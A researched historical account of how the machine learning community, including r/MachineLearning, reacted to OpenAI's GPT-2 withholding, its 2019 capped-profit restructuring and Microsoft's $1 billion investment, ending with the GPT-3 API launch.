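# r/MachineLearning and OpenAI's 2019 capped-profit restructuring and Microsoft deal

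## What OpenAI had promised, and the quarrel over GPT-2, 2015 to February 2019

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In March 2019 it moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, whose investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money, and in July it took $1 billion from Microsoft. Machine learning researchers and enthusiasts argued about both steps, including on r/MachineLearning, a Reddit forum. This account of the forum relies on second-hand records (press reports, essays and a doctoral thesis), not on its threads.

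Researchers, students and practitioners used r/MachineLearning to discuss new papers and news of their field, and what laboratories shared affected their own work. According to *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, researchers at the time customarily posted their papers free online and their code on GitHub. If a model took a lot of computing to train, they were also under some pressure to upload the trained model. A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, check its makers' claims and build on it. Without them, a person has to pay to train the model again, which a large company can afford but a student usually can't.

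### The founding statement

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, announced the laboratory on December 11, 2015. OpenAI (2015) wrote that its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

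Much of the statement expressed hopes. The founders were "hoping to grow" OpenAI into an institution that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest, and they called the venture's outcome uncertain. The statement made fewer commitments. OpenAI would be a nonprofit, build value for everyone rather than for shareholders, and share any patents with the world. Its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", but the statement did not require them to, and it did not mention trained models.

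The press reported a stronger promise than OpenAI's statement had made. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, wrote in Fortune that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available. Anyone who remembered the news story better than the statement had grounds to feel cheated later.

The founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the text that *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced that day. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same wording. The copy on OpenAI's site now also omits "safely" and reads "as possible". That word would have helped OpenAI most in 2019, because it left room from the start for holding something back.

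"Open" could mean three things in all this, and people who quarrelled over OpenAI's name often had different ones in mind:

- **Published research:** the laboratory describes its methods and results in papers that anyone can read.
- **Released code and weights:** outsiders can run the system themselves.
- **Widely shared benefits:** people in general gain from AI, whoever happens to hold the model.

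A laboratory can publish a paper without releasing the model's weights, or withhold both and still say that it is sharing the benefits. As early as 2016, in a private email that became public years later, Sutskever interpreted OpenAI's name to mean shared benefits.

### The Charter

OpenAI restated its principles in the spring of 2018 in its Charter. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives on April 18, OpenAI's Jack Clark described it as recently published (Clark, 2018). The Charter's subject was now artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter is firmer on shared benefits than the founding statement. OpenAI committed to using any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also expected to need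 "substantial resources", a phrase that reads differently in light of the capped-profit restructuring and Microsoft deal the next year.

OpenAI was still publishing most of its research, but in the 2018 Charter it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety, policy and standards research would matter more. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared successive versions of the nonprofit's formal mission statement and found that the 2018 text dropped a line about openly sharing plans and capabilities.

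The warning put the change of policy on record ten months before anyone felt its effects. Earlier in 2018, a group of academics and OpenAI staff had published a report on the malicious use of AI, which raised the question of whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings. According to Shevlane, OpenAI was then the only prominent AI laboratory to argue in public for publishing less.

### What OpenAI withheld in February 2019

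On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in a post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). GPT-2 is a language model, a neural network trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI collected the pages by following Reddit links that had earned at least 3 karma, the site's measure of approval, so Reddit's users had in effect picked the training text. With 1.5 billion parameters, the model was more than ten times the size of its predecessor, GPT.

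GPT-2 could continue a piece of text in a similar style and on the same subject. It turned two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes into a news story featuring a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. It also beat previous records on tests for which it had no special training. It scored 70.7 percent on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The previous best was 63.7 percent, and people score above 92 percent. But it was erratic. OpenAI reported that about half the samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

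OpenAI published a technical paper, some code and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. It said it feared people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It quoted the Charter's sentence about reduced publishing, called the decision an experiment, and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

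OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-2's weights broke no explicit promise in its 2015 statement. It had published the research, and it argued that withholding the weights served the public good. But the refusal did break with custom. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher who argued for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), believed that no AI laboratory had ever declined to open its work on safety grounds before.

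### The charge of hype

A day later, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that academics who worked on language were largely negative. They held that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be keeping it secret to get attention. *The Hacker Learns to Trust* likewise gives "publicity stunt" as the main response in the news and on Twitter, though it sensibly cautions that both favor angry reactions.

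The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big, bad text generator* records some of the Twitter reaction. One user told Clark that OpenAI "might as well call yourselves AIGatekeeper". Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, asked whether people should stop having babies, since any new human might also spread fake news. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model before any researcher he knew of. Zhang says the debate took place on both Reddit and Twitter and captions one picture "Classic Reddit snark", but does not name r/MachineLearning. The surviving jibes with a name and a date come from Twitter, not the subreddit.

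Howard thought the "nothing special" line missed the point. He agreed that there was no leap in method, but said that showing a thing can be done is often the hard part, and that every layperson he had spoken to was stunned. The best evidence of why OpenAI withheld the model is what its staff later told Shevlane. A senior member recalled generating fake stories about Theresa May in an airport and being alarmed at how good they had become. The same person said that withholding the model was partly "a symbolic thing", and that after a Google post about generating long articles, the team wanted to frame the subject before others did. This is testimony from interested parties after the fact, but it fits neither the claim that the decision was just a stunt nor OpenAI's February post, which dwelt on the danger and on publication norms and didn't mention wanting to speak first.

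Shevlane also gives a reason why the charge was almost unavoidable. Calling a model dangerous in a new way implies that the model itself is new, and researchers who already resented industry laboratories for taking too much credit heard this as a boast. One of them wrote "So it's dangerous now" on Twitter, pointing out that GPT-2 had improved on the previous best score on a standard test by only 0.8.

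### Reproducibility, and who gets to study the risk

The objection that most affected ordinary researchers was about access. Zhang argued that open code and models let others check extraordinary claims, and that if a lab as influential as OpenAI stopped sharing, others would do the same. He distinguished "destructive" technologies such as nuclear weapons, which society must restrict, from "deceptive" ones such as Photoshop, which lose much of their power once everybody knows about them, and he placed GPT-2 in the second group. If OpenAI insisted on delaying the release, he wrote, it should at least set a date.

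Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, told VentureBeat that the policy hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and would do little to stop malicious replication. The Wikipedia article *GPT-2* also quotes her calling it the "opposite of open". EFF, the digital rights group, wanted OpenAI to give academics the full model and complained that it had published a list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment.

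Howard estimated that renting eighty graphics processors for a month would cost about $50,000, perhaps double with trial and error, while a patient group could buy eight for around $20,000 and wait ten months. He argued that secrecy would therefore give people a couple of months of warning, but would also shut out small organisations, while a government bent on disinformation could easily pay. He made the case for release but admitted that he did not know whether OpenAI should do it.

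OpenAI's defenders accepted that others could copy the model. OpenAI researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage told VentureBeat that they were not highly confident that good uses would outnumber bad ones. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to Zhang in The Gradient, rejected the comparison with Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

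The quarrel rested on a factual disagreement about whether access to models helps defenders more than attackers. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI thought it did, and in May 2019 presented Grover, a model that wrote fake news and could also be adapted to detect it. Shevlane notes that Elon Musk had made a similar argument at OpenAI's founding, when he said the best defence against the misuse of AI was to put it in as many hands as possible. Detection later fell short of what OpenAI had thought necessary. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* had estimated that a usable system would need 99.9 percent or better.

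### The charge of fear-mongering

Some critics objected more to the headlines than to OpenAI withholding the weights. The Lowdown Blog (2019) reported that many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger and stoking "mass hysteria", and that a joke was circulating about breakthroughs too dangerous to share. The Next Web partly blamed OpenAI's email to journalists. Half of it was about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing models in general, which made it easy to report that this particular model was a menace. OpenAI replied that it had never known the model to be dangerous and just wasn't sure that it was safe. The February post supports this, since OpenAI wrote there about experiment and doubt, but few headlines mentioned either.

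### How the staged release went

OpenAI's later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), presents "staged release", the publication of larger and larger versions over time, as the strategy OpenAI chose in February. But the February post promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months, and OpenAI introduced the term in a May update. When the first critics objected, OpenAI had refused to release the full model and had not said when it would. The timetable it later adopted met part of Zhang's demand.

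| 2019 | Largest public version, in parameters | Released alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (at first given as 117 million) | Technical paper, sampling code |
| May | 355 million (at first 345 million) | Samples of output from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million (at first 762 million) | Technical report, model agreement for sharing with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | Detection model |

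The scheme needed other groups to hold back too. Several did, including Hugging Face and AI21 Labs. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced a copy he had made with about $43,000 worth of free Google computing. It was weaker than the original, and he decided not to release it after a safety researcher persuaded him that the norm of caution was worth protecting. On August 20 OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet published a full-size model. Two days later a pair of graduate students at Brown University published one. They had wanted to study GPT-2 but couldn't get access, which supports the critics' view that secrecy provoked copying. Shevlane estimates that the policy delayed malicious users by four to seven months and calls it a partial success.

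When the full model came out in November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That gave critics only weak support for calling the alarm false, because OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat, and a partner institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

None of this had happened when OpenAI announced OpenAI LP on March 11, 2019. The GPT-2 post was then 25 days old, and OpenAI was still withholding the full model, with no release date.

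## The capped-profit company and the reaction to it, March 2019

OpenAI set up OpenAI LP to raise money. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had decided to grow much faster than planned and would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, AI supercomputers and staff. It knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise so much and still serve its mission, so it designed a hybrid of a company and a charity.

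TechCrunch took this as an admission that a nonprofit was unlikely to find the money, and the donation record supports that reading. In 2015, the founders had announced commitments of $1 billion. According to OpenAI figures in ITPro's *OpenAI is shifting to a for-profit corporate structure*, donors gave $137 million, and cloud companies added credits and discounts. OpenAI estimated in 2019 that building AGI would take $10 billion.

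Emails from 2017 show why OpenAI's leaders had come to want so much computing. OpenAI (2024) selected and published them while Elon Musk, a co-founder, was suing it, so the selection may favor its side. In June 2017 Sutskever explained to Musk that a large cluster used to let a laboratory run more experiments but not larger ones, so a university could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to run a single experiment on hundreds of graphics processors. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to stay competitive had grown 10 to 100 times.

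### How OpenAI LP worked

In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, and the limited partners share in the returns without running it. OpenAI Nonprofit was the general partner of OpenAI LP, and the partnership's investors and employees were the limited partners. Early investors included Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. The partnership employed about 100 people, who worked on AI capabilities, safety and policy. OpenAI Nonprofit kept the educational programs and some policy initiatives.

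The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Three of its eight members were employees: Brockman, Sutskever and Sam Altman, the chief executive. The other five, including Hoffman, were outsiders. (OpenAI's page now lists Shivon Zilis as one of the five, but TechCrunch and Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) listed Sue Yoon at the time, so OpenAI has apparently changed the list.) At most three members, a minority of the board, could own a stake in the partnership at any one time. Members with a stake could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including any decision about payouts.

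Every investor and employee also signed an agreement that OpenAI LP's duty to the Charter always came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. The paperwork opened with a warning about this in a big purple box. OpenAI repeated that it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values if that would avoid a race at the expense of safety, and that investors might then get nothing.

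Each limited partner negotiated a cap on returns in advance, and for the first round of investors OpenAI set it at 100 times the investment. In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million could collect up to $1 billion. If the investor's share of the returns came to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and OpenAI Nonprofit would get the other $500 million. If it came to $900 million, the investor would keep all of it and the nonprofit would get nothing.

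OpenAI said it expected to offer later investors a lower multiple but didn't commit to a number. For this reason, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a later forum post, argues that OpenAI was better described as a company that tended to negotiate caps with its investors than as a "capped-profit company". In 2021 Altman said the cap was down to single digits.

OpenAI had no plan yet for earning these returns. It intended to focus on research, not commercial products, and hoped to work out how to make money only after creating safe AGI. It did not mention papers, code or weights in the announcement, except to point to its past research. It promised to share the benefits of AGI, which is what Sutskever had privately preferred "open" to mean since 2016.

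### One fewer nonprofit

The fullest account of how researchers took the news is Alex Irpan's *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*. Irpan, a machine learning researcher, wrote it on March 12, 2019, the day after the announcement. He shared it with few people at first because the subject was touchy and he didn't want to be caught up in the dispute, then published it with light edits after the Microsoft deal. He described the field as a whole and did not name r/MachineLearning, so his account can't show which arguments prevailed there. TechCrunch quoted a recent Reddit comment in which Sutskever said that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge without "massively increasing our compute investment", but it did not say where on Reddit he had posted it.

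Irpan wrote that reactions ranged from "yeah makes sense" to outrage. His own was close to a long, doubtful "okay". Those who were outraged felt betrayed because they had valued OpenAI for standing outside the incentives of for-profit companies. The world already had plenty of AI startups, and they wondered what set OpenAI apart if it now had investors to repay.

Reporters raised the same objection. TechCrunch and Tech Brew's *OpenAI, You've Changed* (2019) both cited the 2015 promise of research free from the need for a financial return, and TechCrunch thought the promise left little room for interpretation. Vice wrote that OpenAI now existed partly to enrich venture capitalists. Nonprofit Quarterly proposed the term "partial inurement" for a board on which some members could hold stakes. Inurement is the legal term for a charity's earnings going to its insiders, which US law forbids. Nonprofit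 Quarterly also wrongly said that OpenAI would cease to be a nonprofit, when OpenAI Nonprofit still existed and controlled the company.

OpenAI answered that it had changed its means but kept its mission. Jack Clark, its policy director, told TechCrunch that the people involved had been discussing the change for more than a year and that it wasn't much of a shift internally. Irpan saw current and former employees tweeting cautious support, though he warned that this was a biased sample. A laboratory founded to make AGI go well attracts people who think AGI is close, and they are likely to agree that the laboratory needs the money. He also doubted that a company had to be worse than a charity at making AGI go well. As he put it, "You can't make money if you're dead," and the big technology companies had groups working on AI's effects on society.

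These replies answer the charge that OpenAI had stopped caring about humanity, but they are less of an answer to someone who valued the nonprofit form itself, as OpenAI's own leaders had. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that the laboratory's biggest tool was "the moral high ground", and that to keep it they must "try our best to remain a non-profit". He also wanted researchers to see OpenAI as a place that benefited them and kept other laboratories open by its example. The critics of 2019 couldn't have read this email, but they were complaining about the loss of what Brockman had wanted to protect. Brockman and Musk had both favored a for-profit in the summer of 2017, about half a year before the email, but their talks collapsed that September over how much control Musk would have.

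Some critics had never believed in the nonprofit, so they did not feel betrayed. In July 2019, after the Microsoft deal had revived the argument, the Berkeley machine learning professor Ben Recht told Fortune (2019) that anyone who thought Musk and Altman were building something for the good of mankind had been fooling themselves. He called OpenAI a "weird Silicon Valley vanity project".

### Was 100x a cap at all?

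The cap of 100 times an investor's money drew more mockery than anything else in the announcement. TechCrunch understood why people thought the profits were "limited" in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times would have served many of the same goals. On a $10 million investment, that would have meant a ceiling of $100 million or $200 million instead of $1 billion. Vice called the caps "extremely modest", meaning that they hardly restrained anyone. Setting the cap so high also implied that such returns were possible. According to *OpenAI Under Fire*, a newsletter's summary of an investigation that MIT Technology Review published in 2020, critics called the limit a ploy to make people expect exaggerated returns.

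Irpan reckoned that a hundredfold return is about what an investor makes by getting into a really good startup early, though the very best have returned more. So the cap would never affect the great majority of investments.

OpenAI defended the multiple by saying that first-round investors were taking a large risk and that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. The first round raised $100 million, according to ITPro, so a 100x cap would limit those investors to $10 billion in total. If OpenAI built AGI and had $1 trillion to distribute, that would be 1 percent of it, and the nonprofit might well get most of the rest, even after later investors and employees had taken their shares. If OpenAI only became a successful software company, and the first round's share of the returns came to $5 billion, the investors would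 keep all of it, as they would in any other startup.

The cap therefore protected the public only if OpenAI made an enormous amount of money. People who expected AGI soon could regard it as a serious commitment to give most of a fortune away, while those who didn't could fairly say that it would never take effect. TechCrunch compared the cap to an offer of great terms on Martian real estate.

### Whether the terms would last

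Some of the people Irpan described worried less about the terms than about how long they would last. OpenAI had just turned from a nonprofit into a capped-profit company, and they wondered what would stop it from going further or raising the profit cap from 100x to 1,000x. They also wondered whether board members with financial stakes could use their wealth to win over the others. Irpan added that an organization's culture can erode slowly, and that this might be the first step.

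OpenAI's answer to the question about the board was that members with stakes could not vote on payouts or other conflicts. This rule was stricter than a startup's investors would normally accept. But OpenAI did not explain who would decide which votes counted as conflicts, or how the rule applied to Hoffman, whose charitable foundation had invested.

The founders' own emails give the critics some support. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of a financial return two or three years away drive their decisions in the negotiations. They wrote that they had not pushed back on Musk's demand for control because they thought their equity was good enough. Brockman and Sutskever both sat on the board that controlled OpenAI LP in 2019. Their admission shows that a financial stake could sway even people who believed in the mission, but it is also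 a good argument for the voting rule that OpenAI later adopted.

OpenAI was candid, but not very reassuring, about whether the terms could change. It said it was committed to the mission "legally and personally", but that it might update the structure as the world changed. It did not rule out a higher cap. The agreements investors and employees signed gave the board a good deal of power over them, and Altman wrote in a text message in 2022 that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it. If so, the board mattered much more than the size of the cap, because a board with that power could protect the mission whether the cap was 100x or 1,000x. But the board would have to keep that power and be willing to use it, and nobody outside OpenAI could judge in March 2019 whether it would do either.

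### Did OpenAI believe its own argument?

Irpan thought many critics saw OpenAI LP as a repeat of the GPT-2 dispute. They already believed OpenAI exaggerated its results to get attention, and now it had investors to impress. Vice wrote that hype about AI would probably serve OpenAI's financial interests. Changelog's *OpenAI creates a "capped-profit" to help build artificial general intelligence*, a short news item for software developers, recorded the complaint that OpenAI was presenting money as the only barrier to AGI.

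OpenAI's supporters generally thought AGI had a serious chance of arriving soon, though "serious" might mean only 5 percent. They believed a lab without billions of dollars would have no say in how AGI turned out, so taking investment was a necessary evil. Some wrote blog posts explaining this to the critics, which Irpan thought was a waste of time. He wrote that the critics already understood the argument but didn't think OpenAI believed it, and saw it as a front for staying solvent. Each side assumed the other thought the way it did, so neither could accept that the other was sincere. Irpan had some sympathy with the doubters, because people who had been in the field a long time had probably seen companies mislead their investors, and nobody was obliged to take OpenAI at its word.

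Irpan was guessing at motives, but the emails published in 2024 make it possible to check part of his explanation. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that AGI could probably be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. By his timetable, it might arrive in six to eight years. He thought OpenAI was also "still missing several key ideas", but he expected researchers with enough hardware to find them. So OpenAI's leaders were saying much the same in private as they later said in public, though this isn't conclusive, because Musk was OpenAI's main backer and Sutskever was asking for more machines. Parts of the email were also wildly optimistic. Sutskever promised that by the end of the next month OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a neural network.

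Better evidence comes from that September, when Brockman and Sutskever balked at Musk's terms and told him the deal could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until it committed to staying a nonprofit. If they had used AGI only as a sales pitch, they would have had little reason to risk losing their richest supporter over who would control it, though they may also just not have wanted him as a boss.

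OpenAI wanted to expand and to keep up with Google. Tech Brew had guessed this, writing that competition was the obvious reason OpenAI had left unsaid. A need to stay solvent doesn't explain the restructuring well, because in December 2018, three months before the announcement, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two more years, even if it grew aggressively.

But the critics were right that talk of AGI brought in money. In the January 2018 email, Brockman reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might really happen within ten years. He wrote that these people had an appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. He seems to have believed the forecast and also noticed that it attracted donors and investors. OpenAI was both sincere and raising money, while Irpan's two camps argued over which it was.

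His explanation also leaves out the critics whose objections did not depend on whether OpenAI was sincere. Someone could accept that every founder expected AGI within ten years and still object to the loss of a nonprofit, or worry that the board would give way. They might object more strongly, since a company close to building AGI would face more pressure from its investors than one decades away.

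Irpan had put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 10 percent, and by the time he published he had moved the date up to 2035. He considered two outcomes, but not the possibility that OpenAI might find something to sell before it reached AGI. If AGI came soon, OpenAI would have needed the money, and he trusted it to act responsibly because it already had a safety team. If AGI didn't come soon, some venture capitalists would lose their investment and the world would get some interesting research.

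## Microsoft's investment and the exclusive GPT-3 licence, July 2019 to 2020

By the summer of 2019, OpenAI no longer planned to wait for AGI before earning money. On July 22, it announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion in the company. The two companies would build AI supercomputers on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and Microsoft would become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) wrote that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, but that this would change its focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercializing them.

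Microsoft (2019) said in its press release that it would be the preferred partner for "new AI technologies", without OpenAI's limit to technology that came before AGI. That limit kept AGI itself out of the licensing plan. But OpenAI's announcement did not say who would decide that a system was AGI, and it described AGI differently from the Charter. The Charter's test was performance at economically valuable work, while the July announcement's was whether a system could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. Willison, who later traced the clause, saw a problem with signing an agreement that depends on knowing when someone has achieved AGI. In 2019 the limit excluded nothing, since OpenAI had no system that met either description.

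Ben Recht, the Berkeley professor who had called OpenAI a vanity project, said in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) that he was puzzled Microsoft wanted the deal, since it already had Microsoft Research. Exhibits in Musk's lawsuit later showed some of Microsoft's reasons. According to GeekWire, a technology news site, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, asked the board to approve the investment in a confidential memo in June 2019. Scott warned that Google had gained a lead by building its own systems for training AI, and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" what Google had achieved. He also wanted a customer that would push Azure hard enough to show Microsoft what it needed to build.

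### How Microsoft paid, and what it could earn

Altman said most of the $1 billion would go on computing, according to *How $1bn from Microsoft could help to mimic the brain*, a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. In the same report, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company might spread the investment over a decade or more. Packt, a technology publisher, reported without giving a source that OpenAI could call for the money as needed and planned to spend it in less than five years.

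Accounts also differ on the form of the investment. *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) reported that Altman told a conference in October 2019 that it was "cash" and not just $1 billion of credits for Azure. The Information later reported that the deal had included a lot of Azure credits, and that OpenAI had barely generated any revenue for Azure as a result. Its report drew on internal data, which makes it hard to dismiss. The two accounts could both be right if Microsoft gave OpenAI credits on top of the cash, but neither establishes whether it did.

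Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft's stake in the company was significant but not a majority. Microsoft was also entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it.

OpenAI would not disclose the cap on Microsoft's returns, saying only that Microsoft was not part of the first round, which had a 100x cap. Years later, the lawsuit made public an email about the cap from Hood, Microsoft's finance chief. On July 14, eight days before the announcement, she told Nadella and others that it was "larger than 90% of public companies", according to Gizmodo. She seems to have meant that Microsoft could earn more from OpenAI than most listed companies were worth. She doubted that the cap was "terribly constraining" or "terribly altruistic". In March, journalists had mocked the first round's cap for much the same reason.

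Another document shows that in January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion Microsoft had committed in total by then, as GeekWire reported from the trial. That is a multiple of about seven, but it is an average that includes much larger investments made after 2019, so the 2019 multiple may have been quite different.

### The reaction to the deal

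The deal attracted much more attention than OpenAI LP had in March. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, the Microsoft story scored 1,119 points and the OpenAI LP story 269, according to Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*. No other OpenAI story on its list for 2019 scored as high. These points measure interest, not disapproval, and do not measure the reaction on r/MachineLearning. The reactions below come from Twitter, Hacker News, another forum and press interviews, and none is on record as an r/MachineLearning post.

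Many people noticed that Microsoft would get much of its money back. A commenter on EdoArad's Effective Altruism Forum post, *Microsoft invests 1b$ in OpenAI* (2019), guessed this within an hour, and The Next Web wrote that Microsoft expected to recover its whole investment through OpenAI's payments for computing. OpenAI didn't dispute the point. Altman had said where most of the money would go, and Brockman wrote on Hacker News that OpenAI would be spending a lot with Microsoft, according to Boykis's *I spent $1 billion and all I got was a Rubik's cube* (2019).

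This was a fairly weak accusation, because OpenAI was already spending millions of dollars on cloud computing from companies such as Google and Amazon, and would have had to buy computing from somebody. OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft was a more serious consequence. Under the contract, Microsoft would eventually become its only source of computing, so if OpenAI quarrelled with its investor, it could also lose access to the machines it needed for research.

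The word "exclusive" bothered people who remembered OpenAI's founding statement. TechCrunch's *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI in new multiyear partnership* (2019) contrasted the word with OpenAI's early principle that it would "freely collaborate" with other researchers, but also noted that OpenAI now had a for-profit arm and had warned in its Charter that it would publish less. Stephen Merity, a deep learning researcher, was harsher, writing on Twitter that he no longer knew what OpenAI was and accusing it of using the distinction between pre-AGI and AGI to license closed technology through another company.

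Brockman's answers on Hacker News did little to reassure such critics. A second commenter on EdoArad's post summarized him as saying that OpenAI might keep more of its technology private or for commercial use, with only "a very soft maybe" on eventually publishing it. If the summary is accurate, OpenAI's position had changed. It had previously justified secrecy, both in the Charter and over GPT-2, by citing safety and security, and had not mentioned holding work back to sell it.

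Another complaint was that OpenAI, which its founders had meant to keep powerful AI out of corporate hands, had "Got Into Bed With Microsoft", in the words of the headline on Kahn's article. Musk had worried at the start about one company owning the intellectual property for AGI. The novelist Robin Sloan called the investment "a victory for capital". The AI researcher François Chollet wrote of "cult-like, beyond-parody PR", though he worked for Google, the rival that OpenAI and Microsoft were trying to catch.

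Brockman saw no contradiction between licensing and OpenAI's founding philosophy. He told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse if a licence went against its mission. The licences would pay for work on AGI. OpenAI also repeated its argument from March that AGI would be worth far more than the investors' caps.

The reply shows that OpenAI had a right to refuse, but the critics doubted it would refuse a company that supplied its money and computers. The argument about AGI's value was no stronger than in March, because the licences would make money for Microsoft even if AGI never arrived.

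Scott, at Microsoft, had raised the critics' objection before they did. In March 2018, after hearing about OpenAI's commercial plans, he wondered in an email whether its big donors knew of them. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for-profit thing on its back". When he testified in 2026, he said that he had been asking whether OpenAI had the standing to pursue its plans, not questioning its mission, and that he had been thinking of Reid Hoffman. Later in 2018 he learned that Hoffman was himself investing in the for-profit company. That removed his worry about Hoffman, but it didn't help the researchers who had supported OpenAI with their goodwill and had no stake in the company.

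### The Rubik's Cube and Hao's investigation

After the deal, critics began to attribute OpenAI's publicity to its need to please Microsoft. On October 15, 2019, OpenAI announced that it had trained an AI system to solve a Rubik's Cube with a human-like robot hand. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticized claims about AI, called OpenAI's blog post misleading and published a comparison of what OpenAI had implied with what it had done. The advance was in holding the cube and turning its faces without dropping it, but a reader of the headline could easily have thought it was in working out which faces to turn.

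OpenAI had itself reported that the hand succeeded only 60 percent of the time, and only 20 percent when the cube was as scrambled as possible. The dispute was therefore about emphasis, as it had been with GPT-2.

Boykis, a data scientist, suspected that the investment was partly responsible. She argued that an investor who expects returns can influence a company in many ways, and that OpenAI might now have to produce more attention-grabbing results to keep Microsoft happy. Her worry about the future was reasonable, but the Rubik's Cube was a poor example because OpenAI had been working on it since May 2017, more than two years before the deal. Researchers had also accused OpenAI of hype over GPT-2, when it had no Microsoft money. Boykis mentions "Reddit threads" about the dispute but doesn't name the subreddits.

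In February 2020, Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review published the first detailed evidence from inside OpenAI to support the complaint about secrecy. She spent three days at the office and did nearly three dozen interviews for *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), she found "a misalignment" between what OpenAI professed in public and how it operated in private. OpenAI had made employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbidden them to talk to the press, according to the summary of her findings in *OpenAI Under Fire*. It was also keeping some projects quiet, whereas in 2016 it had given everyone full access to Gym, its software for training AI by trial and error.

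Companies often have rules like these. They looked worse at OpenAI because it had publicly said it would be different, and because Hao found it secretive about more than dangerous models. But she also reported that employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive and that half of them expected it within 15 years, which is evidence against the charge that OpenAI's talk of AGI was a sales pitch.

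Musk responded by calling for transparency and regulation, and tweeted that his confidence in OpenAI's research director, Dario Amodei, was "not high" on safety, according to Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism*. Other readers thought Hao's tone was far more accusing than her findings justified. One reader with a middle view argued that people would always expect openness from a laboratory with "open" in its name, since most would never hear that the Charter had changed the policy.

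The same reader objected to how OpenAI had communicated its decision on GPT-2 and linked to an r/MachineLearning thread as an example of the strong negative reaction. The poster asked in the title whether to release "my MNIST model". MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits that beginners practise on, so the thread was presumably a joke about OpenAI's caution. The link is rare direct evidence of the subreddit's part in the argument over OpenAI's openness, though it concerns GPT-2 rather than Microsoft.

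### The exclusive licence

Within six months of the deal, the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The new language model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June 2020 OpenAI began to offer it through an API, a service that lets a developer's program send text to the model and receive text back. OpenAI (2020) called this its "first commercial product", eleven months after saying that building a product would mean changing its focus.

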